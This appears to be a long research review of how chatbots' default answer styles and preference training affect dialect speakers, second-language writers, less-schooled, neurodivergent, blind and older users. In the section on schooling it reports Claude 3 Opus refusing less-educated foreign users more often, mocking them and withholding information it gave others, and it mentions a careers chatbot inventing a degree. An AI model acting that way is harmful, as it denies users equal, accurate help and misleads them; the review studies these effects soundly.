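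Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one that put security first. When they instead asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

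To test whether varied candidates help with training, they used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o stand in for a user who consistently held a given value, choosing the answer that fit it best. They then trained Llama models on these choices. With ordinary candidates, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the untuned models only about half the time, so they had learned very little. The same was true with PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 models. With varied candidates from just one model, the figure rose to about 70–90%.

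The same model labelled the choices and graded the results, so the absolute figures may be too high. But both steps were the same for each kind of candidate, so the large difference between the kinds is convincing. The researchers then used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

The problem is probably less severe for style than for values. Some models write much more than others, so responses from different models often differ in length. Pairs from a single model differ in length less often, and would do so even less if training made the model's outputs less diverse. Limiting length differences in Olmo 3's chat pairs to 100 tokens made answers shorter, but such a limit also removes the pairs that would best show which people want much shorter answers.

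The mix of candidates also affects the scores, because an answer's Borda count depends on which answers it competes against. In the earlier three-answer example, B ranks first. If the pool contains ten near-copies of A, which tie with one another, A's Borda count becomes 0.52 and B's falls to 0.45. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The ranking can therefore change just because the starting model produces one style very often.

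### Differences between groups

Disagreement between users matters more for the hypothesis if it depends on traits that can be identified in advance, such as age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) looked for such patterns using HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topics, sent each message to two unnamed models at once and had to exchange at least three messages before judging.

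A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

This is fairly good evidence that age is related to which models people prefer, but not that style causes the difference. The models also differed in knowledge and speed, and people of different ages may have asked about different things. Petrova and colleagues did not test whether length or formatting explained the shifts. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preference could move one of them several places in the ranking. All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplies study participants and so benefits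 if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples.

People can also differ without being in conflict if several answers are acceptable to most of them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark answers to locally relevant questions as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged the three answers to each of 107 prompts and could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support.

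The paper discusses a hypothetical question about the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A training target that keeps only the most popular answer would lose the other. In the study's data, the answer in the third position had majority support on 73 prompts but was selected as the winner on only 14. Some of these selections were arbitrary, because 44 prompts had a tie for first place.

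The 79% mainly shows that people found most of the answers acceptable. It does not reveal distinct groups with different standards. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. An ordinary reward model also gives similar scores to two answers that are about equally popular, so the policy may continue to give both unless optimisation is strong.

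The finding can even support a shared default, because giving everyone the most popular answer may do little harm if most people accept several. But Chua and colleagues did not ask how much worse a person's second choice was, so we can't tell whether the loss of variety is harmless or a real disadvantage.

### When one default is good enough

Defenders of a shared default can argue that most people's tastes are too similar, or too hard to learn, for personalisation to be worth much. Chen and colleagues tested whether information about individual PRISM participants helped a model predict which answers those participants would prefer in conversations it had not seen. The best use of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled preferences raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues also cite PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the participants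 two years later, in which fine-tuning on a person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over fine-tuning on pooled preferences.

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that personalisation could achieve more. They simulated users with the tastes they had estimated from Arena and gave each one the most suitable of ten models' answers. These answers beat those from the single best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time. Answers chosen to suit the prompt alone won only 54% of the time.

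These results are compatible, because Fradkin and colleagues assumed that the system knew each user's tastes exactly, whereas Chen and colleagues had to infer them from a few conversations. In a further simulation, 40 comparisons per user, far more than most PRISM participants provided, captured 58% of the extra benefit of knowing the user. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how much any one person benefits, so a few people could gain a lot even if the average gain is small.

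The other defence is that users can ask for a different style. Fradkin and colleagues simulated this by adding a description of each user's tastes to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with these descriptions beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time, a slightly better result than choosing among ten models gave. In principle, then, simple instructions can achieve much of what a more complicated system would. However, the test used only 100 prompts and no new human votes, and a large part of the gain came from users' preferences for links.

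The simulated descriptions were also accurate, but real ones may not be. In PRISM, people's direct requests about length predicted how much weight they put on it, but the priorities they gave in a survey, such as factual or creative answers, did not. Asking users on a settings page whether they want three sentences or three paragraphs will probably reveal more than asking whether they value helpfulness.

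In the 60/40 example, if the model gives the long answer unless someone asks for the short one, and five in eight people in the smaller group ask, the average value rises to 0.88, as high as if everyone got the short answer. If they all ask, everyone gets their preferred answer and the average is 1.0. People with strong preferences also have the most reason to ask, which makes the defence more persuasive. But the calculation leaves out the effort of asking, and anyone in the smaller group who does not ask still gets an answer worth 0.2 to them.

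## Effects on dialect speakers, second-language users and people with less schooling

Language and schooling could put users at a disadvantage in two ways. A model might serve people worse because of how they write, for instance by misunderstanding a question written in dialect. Even if it understands everyone equally well, it might answer in a style that some people find hard to use, such as six dense paragraphs for someone who reads English slowly.

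The hypothesis is mainly about answers that are hard to use, but most researchers have studied how models react to the user's writing or background. They reword a question or add a description of the user, then check the reply themselves or have another model grade it. This can reveal a wrong or badly written answer, but not whether a slow reader had trouble following a good one.

### Reward models and African American Language

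African American Language, also called African American English, is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Speakers can leave out "is", for example, and "ain't nobody" is a regular construction. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models handle African American Language as well as White Mainstream English, their term for standard American English.

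"Rejected Dialects: Biases Against African American Language in Reward Models" used a set of rules to translate 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, both prompts and answers, into African American Language. It left out programming questions and assumed that the better answer was still better after translation. All 17 reward models identified the better answer less often in the translated pairs. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a user asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. In the translated version, it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

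Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matched texts. The table gives the gap in standardised units (Cohen's d), where a positive number means mainstream English scored higher.

| Comparison | Range across the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| Matched texts, translated by rules | +0.44 to +1.03 |
| Matched texts, written by people | −0.65 to +0.34 |
| Two replies to a mainstream English prompt | +0.39 to +0.96 |
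| Two replies to an African American Language prompt | +0.34 to +0.85 |

The large, consistent preference for mainstream English disappeared when people had written the texts. On those 2,365 pairs, nine reward models scored African American Language higher, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear difference. The translation rules may explain part of the contrast. They change spelling to reflect pronunciation, which turned "upload" into "uploat" in one reply, and a reward model may penalise that as a typo. Rewriting twice is meant to cancel this kind of side effect. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they are also a poor match for what reward models normally score.

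Writing the prompt in African American Language made little difference. All 17 reward models still scored the reply in mainstream English higher, so training with them would discourage a model from matching the user's dialect. The dialect replies also came from rule-based translation, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

Matching a user's dialect may not be better. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language gave a chatbot that used it lower ratings for trustworthiness than one that used standard English. Some users may want replies in their own dialect, while others may find such replies presumptuous.

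### A penalty that changes direction

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models and found no uniform penalty for dialect. Training could pass such a penalty on to the policy, which would then give dialect speakers worse answers. The test used 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in standard English and in a version based on rewrites by speakers of African American Language. The two versions differed only in dialect and had the same correct answer.

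Five of the ten reward models scored the standard English versions significantly higher, three scored the dialect versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The direction also depended on the task. Across all ten models, standard English scored 0.43 points higher on programming, but the dialect scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. The difference in mathematics could be due to chance. All the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

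Even reward models with nearly the same origin gave opposite results. The Allen Institute for AI built two from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the version before instruction tuning and one from the version after. The first scored standard English 0.41 points higher, and the second scored it 0.19 points lower.

Elle also used the reward models to score single words as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". Neither is a sensible answer, so this is little evidence about ordinary replies, but it counts against the idea that reward models simply give dialect vocabulary lower scores.

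The two studies are compatible because Elle varied the question and Mire and colleagues mainly varied the reply. The difference matters because, as with length bias, training depends on how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a question score 2 and 1, and the same answers score 1.5 and 0.5 when the question is in dialect. Both lose half a point, so the first is still one point ahead.

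In the formula for the ideal policy, a penalty c that applies to every answer to a prompt gives:

exp((r − c)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(−c/β)

The last factor is the same for every answer to a given question, so rescaling removes it. A reward model could therefore give lower scores whenever a question is in dialect without making the ideal policy's answers worse. The reward model does harm only if the dialect changes how it scores the answers relative to each other.

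The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is a change of this kind, but they translated the answers as well as the prompts into dialect. An assistant that nearly always replies in mainstream English would rarely produce dialect answers. A more realistic test would keep the same two mainstream English answers, change only the dialect of the prompt and check whether the better answer still scored higher.

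### Dialect gaps before preference training

Elle also looked for dialect gaps at other points in a model's development. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, used about 0.07 more tokens per word for African American Language than for standard English. To check whether this caused the gaps in accuracy, Elle tested nine models on text split into single characters. The gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so tokenisation does not seem to be the main cause.

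Nine base models, which had no SFT or preference training, already predicted the dialect versions less well. Their loss averaged about 0.56 nats per token higher, so they gave the actual next token roughly 57% as much probability. This is good evidence that part of the difference comes from pretraining. But a model can assign a phrase low probability and still interpret it correctly, so higher loss does not by itself mean worse answers.

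Finished models gave worse answers to problems written in dialect. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in standard English and 88.0% in dialect. Across eight models, the loss ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. In a separate comparison, dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Unfamiliar spelling therefore probably does not explain the whole loss, though some of the dialect rewrites may have made a problem less precise. Elle did not train any models, so the study could not measure how much each stage of training contributed.

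A model can also understand dialect but replace it with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of six instruction-tuned models on pairs built from 17,479 real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six leaned towards standard English overall, even after text in dialect.

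This matters most when someone asks for help with their own writing, because the model may remove their voice without being asked. The finding concerns style, because both continuations mean the same thing. Preference training could have contributed, but so could pretraining on mostly standard English text. The test did not include earlier versions of the models, which could have helped separate the two causes.

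### Writing in a second language

For people writing in a second language, spelling mistakes may matter less than an unclear request. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English at different levels of fluency. Each translation had a target level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitalisation). They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models.

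The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get replies that were weaker in the same respect. Someone with limited English who asks for help with a cover letter could therefore get one that is correctly spelled but poorly organised.

Less fluent prompts also got lower-quality replies overall. Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-point improvement in the prompt's fluency, depending on the aspect of fluency measured. Going from the lowest level to the highest on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

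Part of this gap may have little to do with language. At the lowest level for content, the translator's instructions were to make the ideas vague, off-topic or insufficient. Such a prompt gives any reader, human or model, less to work with. Zhou and colleagues tried to allow for this by showing the judge a good translation of the original prompt, but they did not give it to the models being tested. When they compared prompts with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better replies, but better organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies.

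Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities. That fits what the models copied, but mechanics had one of the two strongest associations with the overall quality scores. Those scores came from a language model whose ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of two people, and the prompts only imitated second-language writing. The result is a plausible warning about accuracy and usefulness, but the researchers tested only finished models and did not test the effect of preference training.

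### Users who say they had little schooling

The best-known evidence on schooling comes from tests of three models that are now old. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with their answers without one. They used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

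In the main test, the biographies varied by education and English proficiency. All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when the user had little schooling or was not a native English speaker. But the biographies described caricatures, such as Jimmy from Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, who fishes and mends cars in a Russian village.

A more careful comparison used biographies that differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and similar wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

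| Model and test | No biography | US, more schooling | US, less schooling | Iran, more schooling | Iran, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
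| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Only Claude clearly fits the expected pattern, with a very large drop for the less educated Iranian user. GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse on science with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text, rather than the user's background, may therefore have caused its drop.

Claude also refused to choose an answer more often for foreign users with little schooling (10.9% of the time) than when the prompt included no user biography (3.6%). The rate for Americans with little schooling was 3.0%, so low schooling alone did not raise it. GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse foreign users with little schooling more often than they did without a biography.

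When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined refusals, they judged 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In several of these, Claude seems to have misread the task and played the person in the biography it was given, speaking of "my village" or of its own limited "schoolin'". A model answering in character may also give wrong answers on purpose. Such replies would still insult a real user, but real users rarely give their life story before a multiple-choice question. Other replies addressed the user directly and withheld information that Claude gave to everyone else, such as when ovulation occurs.

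Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF might be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. They did not test this or compare the models before and after preference training. Inaccurate ratings would also make answers worse for everyone, unless the chosen answers in the training data were less accurate when the user showed signs of having less schooling.

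Related tests on newer models give mixed results:

- **Identity and dialect.** Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Replies to the dialect instructions were also slightly closer to the reference text, but more negative in tone.
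- **Politics.** *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout refused political questions 13.5% of the time when the user's biography was conservative and 7.0% when it was politically neutral. With biographies of all kinds, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%.
- **Drug safety.** *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found the opposite of the 2024 pattern for schooling. When predicting side effects, ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated users, and a medical version of Llama did better for users with less education.
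- **Explanations for students.** *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) covers four models and students from India and the United States. A student's stated background significantly changed how the models ranked explanations, or the reading level of those they wrote, in 209 of 928 comparisons.

Newer models' answers can evidently still change with who the user says they are, but how they change depends on the model, the trait and the task. Claude 3 Opus gave less educated people worse answers, but that does not show that current models do. The results for students also cast some doubt on the claim that everyone gets the same style. An answer written at a lower reading level may help one student but seem condescending to another.

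### Comparing the stages of training

To find out whether preference training causes any of these gaps, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, using models with about 7 billion parameters built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

The dialect test used transcripts of a word game in which one player gives clues and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. Before any alignment, accuracy was about 5% for Llama and about 8% for Mistral in all three dialects. SFT improved accuracy in all three, but most for American English. The table gives the gain in percentage points for two models built on Mistral.

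| Model after SFT | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point before alignment to as much as 17.1 points afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of the increase, since it alone gave American English 14 to 16 points more than Indian English. Preference training had a much smaller effect. It significantly improved Zephyr's performance on American English compared with Mistral SFT, the model Zephyr was trained from, but made no significant difference in Starling, which was trained from OpenChat.

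SFT may have revealed part of this gap rather than created it. The base models hardly ever guessed correctly, so a difference between dialects had little room to appear. Once SFT taught them to play, any existing weakness in understanding Indian or Nigerian English could have become visible. Accuracy rose for Indian and Nigerian speakers, though they fell further behind Americans.

The results for other languages also depend mainly on SFT data. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, alignment improved most scores and never significantly lowered one. On a test of extracting answers from a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. About 13% of Tülu's SFT data was in languages other than English, compared with roughly 0.1% of Zephyr's. All the aligned models got worse at extracting answers in Bengali, by 0.8% to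 12.7%. Tülu's SFT data contained only 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's contained none.

Ryan and colleagues also found that a biased reward model does not always produce a biased policy. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93), but the policy trained with it did not pick up this ranking. The researchers think the bias did not carry over because the training prompts rarely raised such questions. A reward model's bias against dialect could similarly have little effect if few training prompts or answers are in dialect.

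In this comparison, the researchers could separate the training stages of only three models, and GPT-4 had supplied the preferences for all three. People supplied the preferences for Llama 2 Chat, but Meta had not released its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version, so the effect of human preferences remains unknown.

Preference training therefore looks unlikely to be the main cause of the accuracy gaps between dialects, since base models already predict dialect less well and the largest measured change came with SFT. The drops in accuracy for less educated users and in quality for less fluent prompts were measured in finished models, so they don't show which stage of training caused them. The evidence that preference training is responsible is stronger for style, because reward models favoured mainstream replies even to prompts in dialect. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that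 a policy is closer to mainstream English after preference training than it was after SFT.

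## Effects on neurodivergent, disabled and older users

An answer that most people find slightly wordy may be very hard for others to use. A person with dyslexia may read it slowly, a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may lose track halfway through, and a blind person may have to listen to it from the beginning. If default styles systematically disadvantage some users, these people are likely to be among them.

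In the main studies of these users, researchers have recorded what users say, tested models with invented users, or measured difficulty without separating disabled people from everyone else. None of these studies directly tested whether a model's default style puts disabled users at a disadvantage. A direct test would compare how well and how quickly disabled and non-disabled people understand the same information in that style and in another.

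### What neurodivergent users report

Neurodivergent people think, pay attention or communicate differently from most people, as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia often do. "Neurotypical" describes everyone else. For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 Reddit communities for discussions of ChatGPT and similar tools. Most conditions produced too few posts, so the final dataset covers 27 communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety. The researchers categorised 1,653 posts, comments and replies written between November 2022 and January 2024.

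Some people complained that the answers were too neurotypical. One person with ADHD said that ChatGPT's replies did not capture their way of thinking, so they had to make the extra effort of prompting it many times.

Complaints about neurotypical answers were rare. Difficulties of any kind appeared in about 8% of the autism and ADHD entries, and neurotypical answers accounted for 17% of those difficulties for autism and 20% for ADHD. That is about 1.3% of the autism entries and 1.7% of the ADHD entries, or a handful of posts for each condition. People with ADHD had trouble writing a prompt that worked more often (about 4.3% of entries) than they complained about neurotypical answers.

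In about 8% of their entries, people with dyslexia complained about relying on text at all. One person said they still had to read ChatGPT's answers, although they read slowly and often struggled to understand fully. This person might benefit from shorter answers, and possibly more from spoken ones.

These percentages don't measure how common each problem is among neurodivergent users. People mostly posted about what they used ChatGPT for, and anyone who had given up on it had less reason to post. Carik and colleagues also had no neurotypical comparison group. Their study is good evidence that some people had to work harder to get a useful answer, but not that neurodivergent people had to do so more often than others.

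Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users*, studied a GPT-4 careers chatbot on Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people. They analysed 348 chats from 271 users, 60% of them autistic, and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people. The chatbot used stock phrases such as "quick learner" and "works well under pressure", and described users as thriving in fast-paced environments. Participants found this inauthentic because many of them avoid such workplaces.

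Participants who knew more about AI could correct the chatbot with explicit instructions. Others lacked the confidence to do so, and some blamed themselves for its poor answers. This weakens the argument that users can ask for a different style, because those who most need one may be the least able to ask for it.

These problems are harder to connect to preference training. The phrases are common in cover letters, so the model could have learned them in pretraining. Another problem was a factual error in one cover letter, where the chatbot invented a degree in graphic design. Hall and colleagues also studied only neurodivergent users, and other job-seekers might find the same phrases just as false.

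A chatbot's usual style can also suit neurodivergent people. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* describes an experiment in which 11 autistic people asked both a GPT-4 chatbot and a human adviser disguised as a chatbot for advice about social difficulties at work. Most of them strongly preferred the real chatbot, which gave direct answers, usually in bullet points. The human often asked what they wanted to do and why, which most participants did not want.

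A professional who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. Participants may therefore have preferred a style that was easier to use but came with worse advice. The experiment included only 11 people and did not measure what happened when they followed the advice, so it cannot show whether the chatbot helped them.

### Answers heard through a screen reader

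Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads on-screen text aloud. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who used both chatbots and online forums to solve computer problems. Participants described chatbot answers that were too wordy or fragmented, and instructions that depended on sight, such as "click the green button". They also encountered invented information and broken links.

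Wordy answers could slow blind users more than sighted users because a screen reader presents text in sequence, while a sighted reader can glance down a page and skip to the relevant line. Kodandaram and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people took an average of 106 seconds to navigate search results, compared with about 36 seconds for sighted people. If the same ratio applied to chatbot answers, padding that took a sighted reader 10 seconds to get through would take a blind reader almost 30. The interviews did not measure this, so the calculation only illustrates how large the difference might be.

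Formatting could help or hinder readers. Headings and lists help sighted readers find things quickly, but they help blind readers only if the screen reader can identify them. Kodandaram and colleagues list missing heading labels among the barriers on ordinary web pages. Removing all formatting from chatbot answers could therefore make things worse for some blind users.

"Click the green button" is perhaps the clearest example of an answer that works for most people but doesn't work for a specific group, in this case people who can't see the screen. A sighted rater would have no reason to mark it down, so preference training could leave such instructions uncorrected. But many online tutorials also assume that the reader can see the screen, and a model could learn the habit from them in pretraining.

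Chatbots can also help blind users by gathering information from many pages into one reply and turning visual instructions into keyboard steps. The participants found forums overwhelming too, because useful details were scattered across many posts. A wordy chatbot answer may still take a blind person less effort than the alternatives, even if a sighted person could use it faster.

### Telling the model about a condition

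Users who find that the default response style works badly for them can tell the model about their condition. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested how models respond when they do. Their benchmark, NDBench, uses 24 prompts and four invented users: one who has ADHD, one who is autistic, one who is dyslexic, and one who is autistic and has ADHD. The prompts ask for help with planning, technical explanations, emotional support or ways to act "normal".

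GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every prompt for every user under three conditions, making 576 answers:

1. The model received no system prompt, meaning no standing instructions before the conversation.
2. The system prompt described the user's condition, traits and preferences, including the format and level of detail they wanted.
3. The system prompt contained the same profile and four instructions: use headings and lists, break tasks into steps, do not advise masking, and briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving practical advice.

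Masking means hiding neurodivergent traits to seem neurotypical. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how much it encouraged masking. The table gives the changes in score relative to answers produced without a system prompt.

| Measure | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | +38.8 | +83.8 |
| Headings per answer | +1.57 | +2.24 |
| Words per numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 |
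| Masking score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (originally 0.56) | +0.02 | −0.25 |
| Masking score, GPT-5 (originally 0.78) | −0.02 | −0.28 |

The extra headings mostly show that the models followed the instructions, which asked for headings. The increase in length is more informative, because the average answer grew by 22% with the full instructions even though none of the four asked for longer answers. Longer answers could disadvantage the dyslexic user in particular, but Gupta and Buryi combined the four users' results, so we can't tell whether that user's answers grew as much as the others'.

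Describing the user changed how the answers looked but had little effect on how much they encouraged masking. Masking scores fell clearly only when the instructions ruled out such advice. A person who mentions being autistic might therefore get a reply that looks tailored to them but gives much the same advice.

NDBench measures how models respond to a description of a user, but it doesn't measure whether the responses help anyone. No neurodivergent person took part, and the judges were models of the same kind as those being tested. The answers with full instructions may be easier to follow or just longer.

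Adapting answers to a condition the user discloses can also introduce stereotypes. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave six models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The full experiment produced 345,000 answers.

When users disclosed that they were autistic, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to recommend turning down a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed most, recommending this 15.5% of the time when the prompt did not mention autism and 74.4% when the user was autistic. Disclosure also made most models more likely to advise users to avoid confrontation, stick with familiar choices and stay at home instead of going on a date.

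To check whether stereotypes explained these changes, the researchers also described the user with a stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as "introverted" or "extroverted". If the models treated "autistic" as meaning "introverted", the dilemmas most affected by one description should also be most affected by the other. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the correlation on social invitations was 0.55. But averaged over all twelve stereotypes, each model's correlation was between 0.01 and 0.33. Stereotyping probably explains some of the shift, and general caution towards a user who might be under stress could explain some of the rest.

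Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults. Some found it affirming when a model told them to avoid a draining event, while others found it infantilising and worried that such advice would discourage people from meeting their social needs. One said the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics".

This is strong evidence that disclosure changes what these models recommend, because the researchers varied the disclosure while keeping the dilemmas the same. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the models had to choose between two options, nobody acted on the advice, and newer models may behave differently. The changes also concern the content of the advice more than its style. But they point to a risk in giving each diagnosis its own default, which could replace an answer for the average user with one for an imagined average autistic person.

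### Signs of difficulty in real conversations

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examined more than 84,000 conversations about money or health for signs that users had found an answer hard to follow, since people do not always say so. ChatGPT and Gemini users in the United States had agreed to share the conversations, which date from July to October 2025. Software detected when someone repeated or reworded an earlier request, or asked for clarification because they had not understood the answer.

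Longer answers did not consistently cause more trouble. Each additional word in the average answer was associated with slightly lower odds that the user would repeat a request (odds ratio 0.997 for both money and health). Over 100 words, this comes to about 26% lower odds (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Longer answers may have covered more of what people wanted to know.

Each additional formatting element per 30 words, such as a heading or a bold phrase, was associated with 10% higher odds that users would repeat a request in conversations about money and 12% higher odds in conversations about health. But in health conversations, it was associated with 22% lower odds that users would ask for clarification. Formatting may make an answer easier to understand without giving users what they wanted. Models may also use more formatting for complicated questions, and people are more likely to repeat those questions.

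In conversations about money, longer answers were associated with less confusion when they had few nouns, verbs and adjectives relative to function words such as "the" or "of", and with more confusion when they had many. Shortening an answer by packing the same information into fewer words could therefore make it harder to understand.

Wang and colleagues did not separate users by age or disability, and their closest comparison was by topic. Conversations about mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental conditions had 86% higher odds of a request for clarification than health conversations that did not concern a disease. But the topic does not identify the user, who could be a parent asking about a child's ADHD. These subjects may also be harder to explain.

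The method also misses people who give up quietly. Someone who stops reading a long answer and guesses the rest does not send another message, so the conversation looks successful. If disabled users give up more often than others, counting repeated requests would underestimate their difficulties. The study is good evidence against treating length alone as a measure of difficulty, but it can't show that long answers are harmless to everyone.

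### A randomised trial of simpler text

The best evidence that wording affects comprehension comes from a trial of rewritten web texts. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues used a Gemini model to simplify passages while keeping as much information as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read different versions and asked them multiple-choice questions about the content.

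People who read the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so guessing would give about 20%. The gain remained at about 4 points when participants could not look back at the text while answering.

Simplifying the texts raised accuracy by 14.6 points for biomedical research, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Readers of the simplified texts also rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. Simpler wording seems to help most when the original is difficult, so some texts can benefit greatly even if the average gain is small.

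This trial measured comprehension directly, and because assignment was random, the wording probably caused the difference. However, it did not compare styles of chatbot answer, and simpler text is not necessarily shorter. The researchers chose short passages because, in a pilot study, longer ones turned the task into a search for information. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether people can find the useful sentence in a six-paragraph reply.

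Participants in the study by Guidroz and colleagues used English as their main language and had no educational background in the subject they read about. The study aimed for about 35% of participants to be 55 or older, but it reported comprehension gains by topic, not by age or disability. Guidroz and colleagues mention earlier studies of text comprehension with 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 23 people with dyslexia. Studies that small could easily miss a gain of four percentage points, so the evidence is least precise for the groups most relevant here.

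The trial shows that a language model can make text easier to understand, but the developers reached their final prompt after 824 rounds of automatic refinement, far more effort than an ordinary user would make.

### Small talk and older adults

There is less evidence about older users. In the HUMAINE evaluation, age affected people's rankings of models more than ethnicity or politics did, but a preferred model is not necessarily easier to use. Chattaraman, Kwon and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring a disadvantage. When they tested a shopping assistant, small talk increased information overload for older adults with low internet competence, but not for those with high competence.

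The experiment suggests that a friendly style can require more effort from some older people without affecting others. Competence with the internet mattered within the same age group, so a default designed for "older users" would miss this difference. Because the assistant predates ChatGPT, the experiment is not evidence about the effects of preference training.

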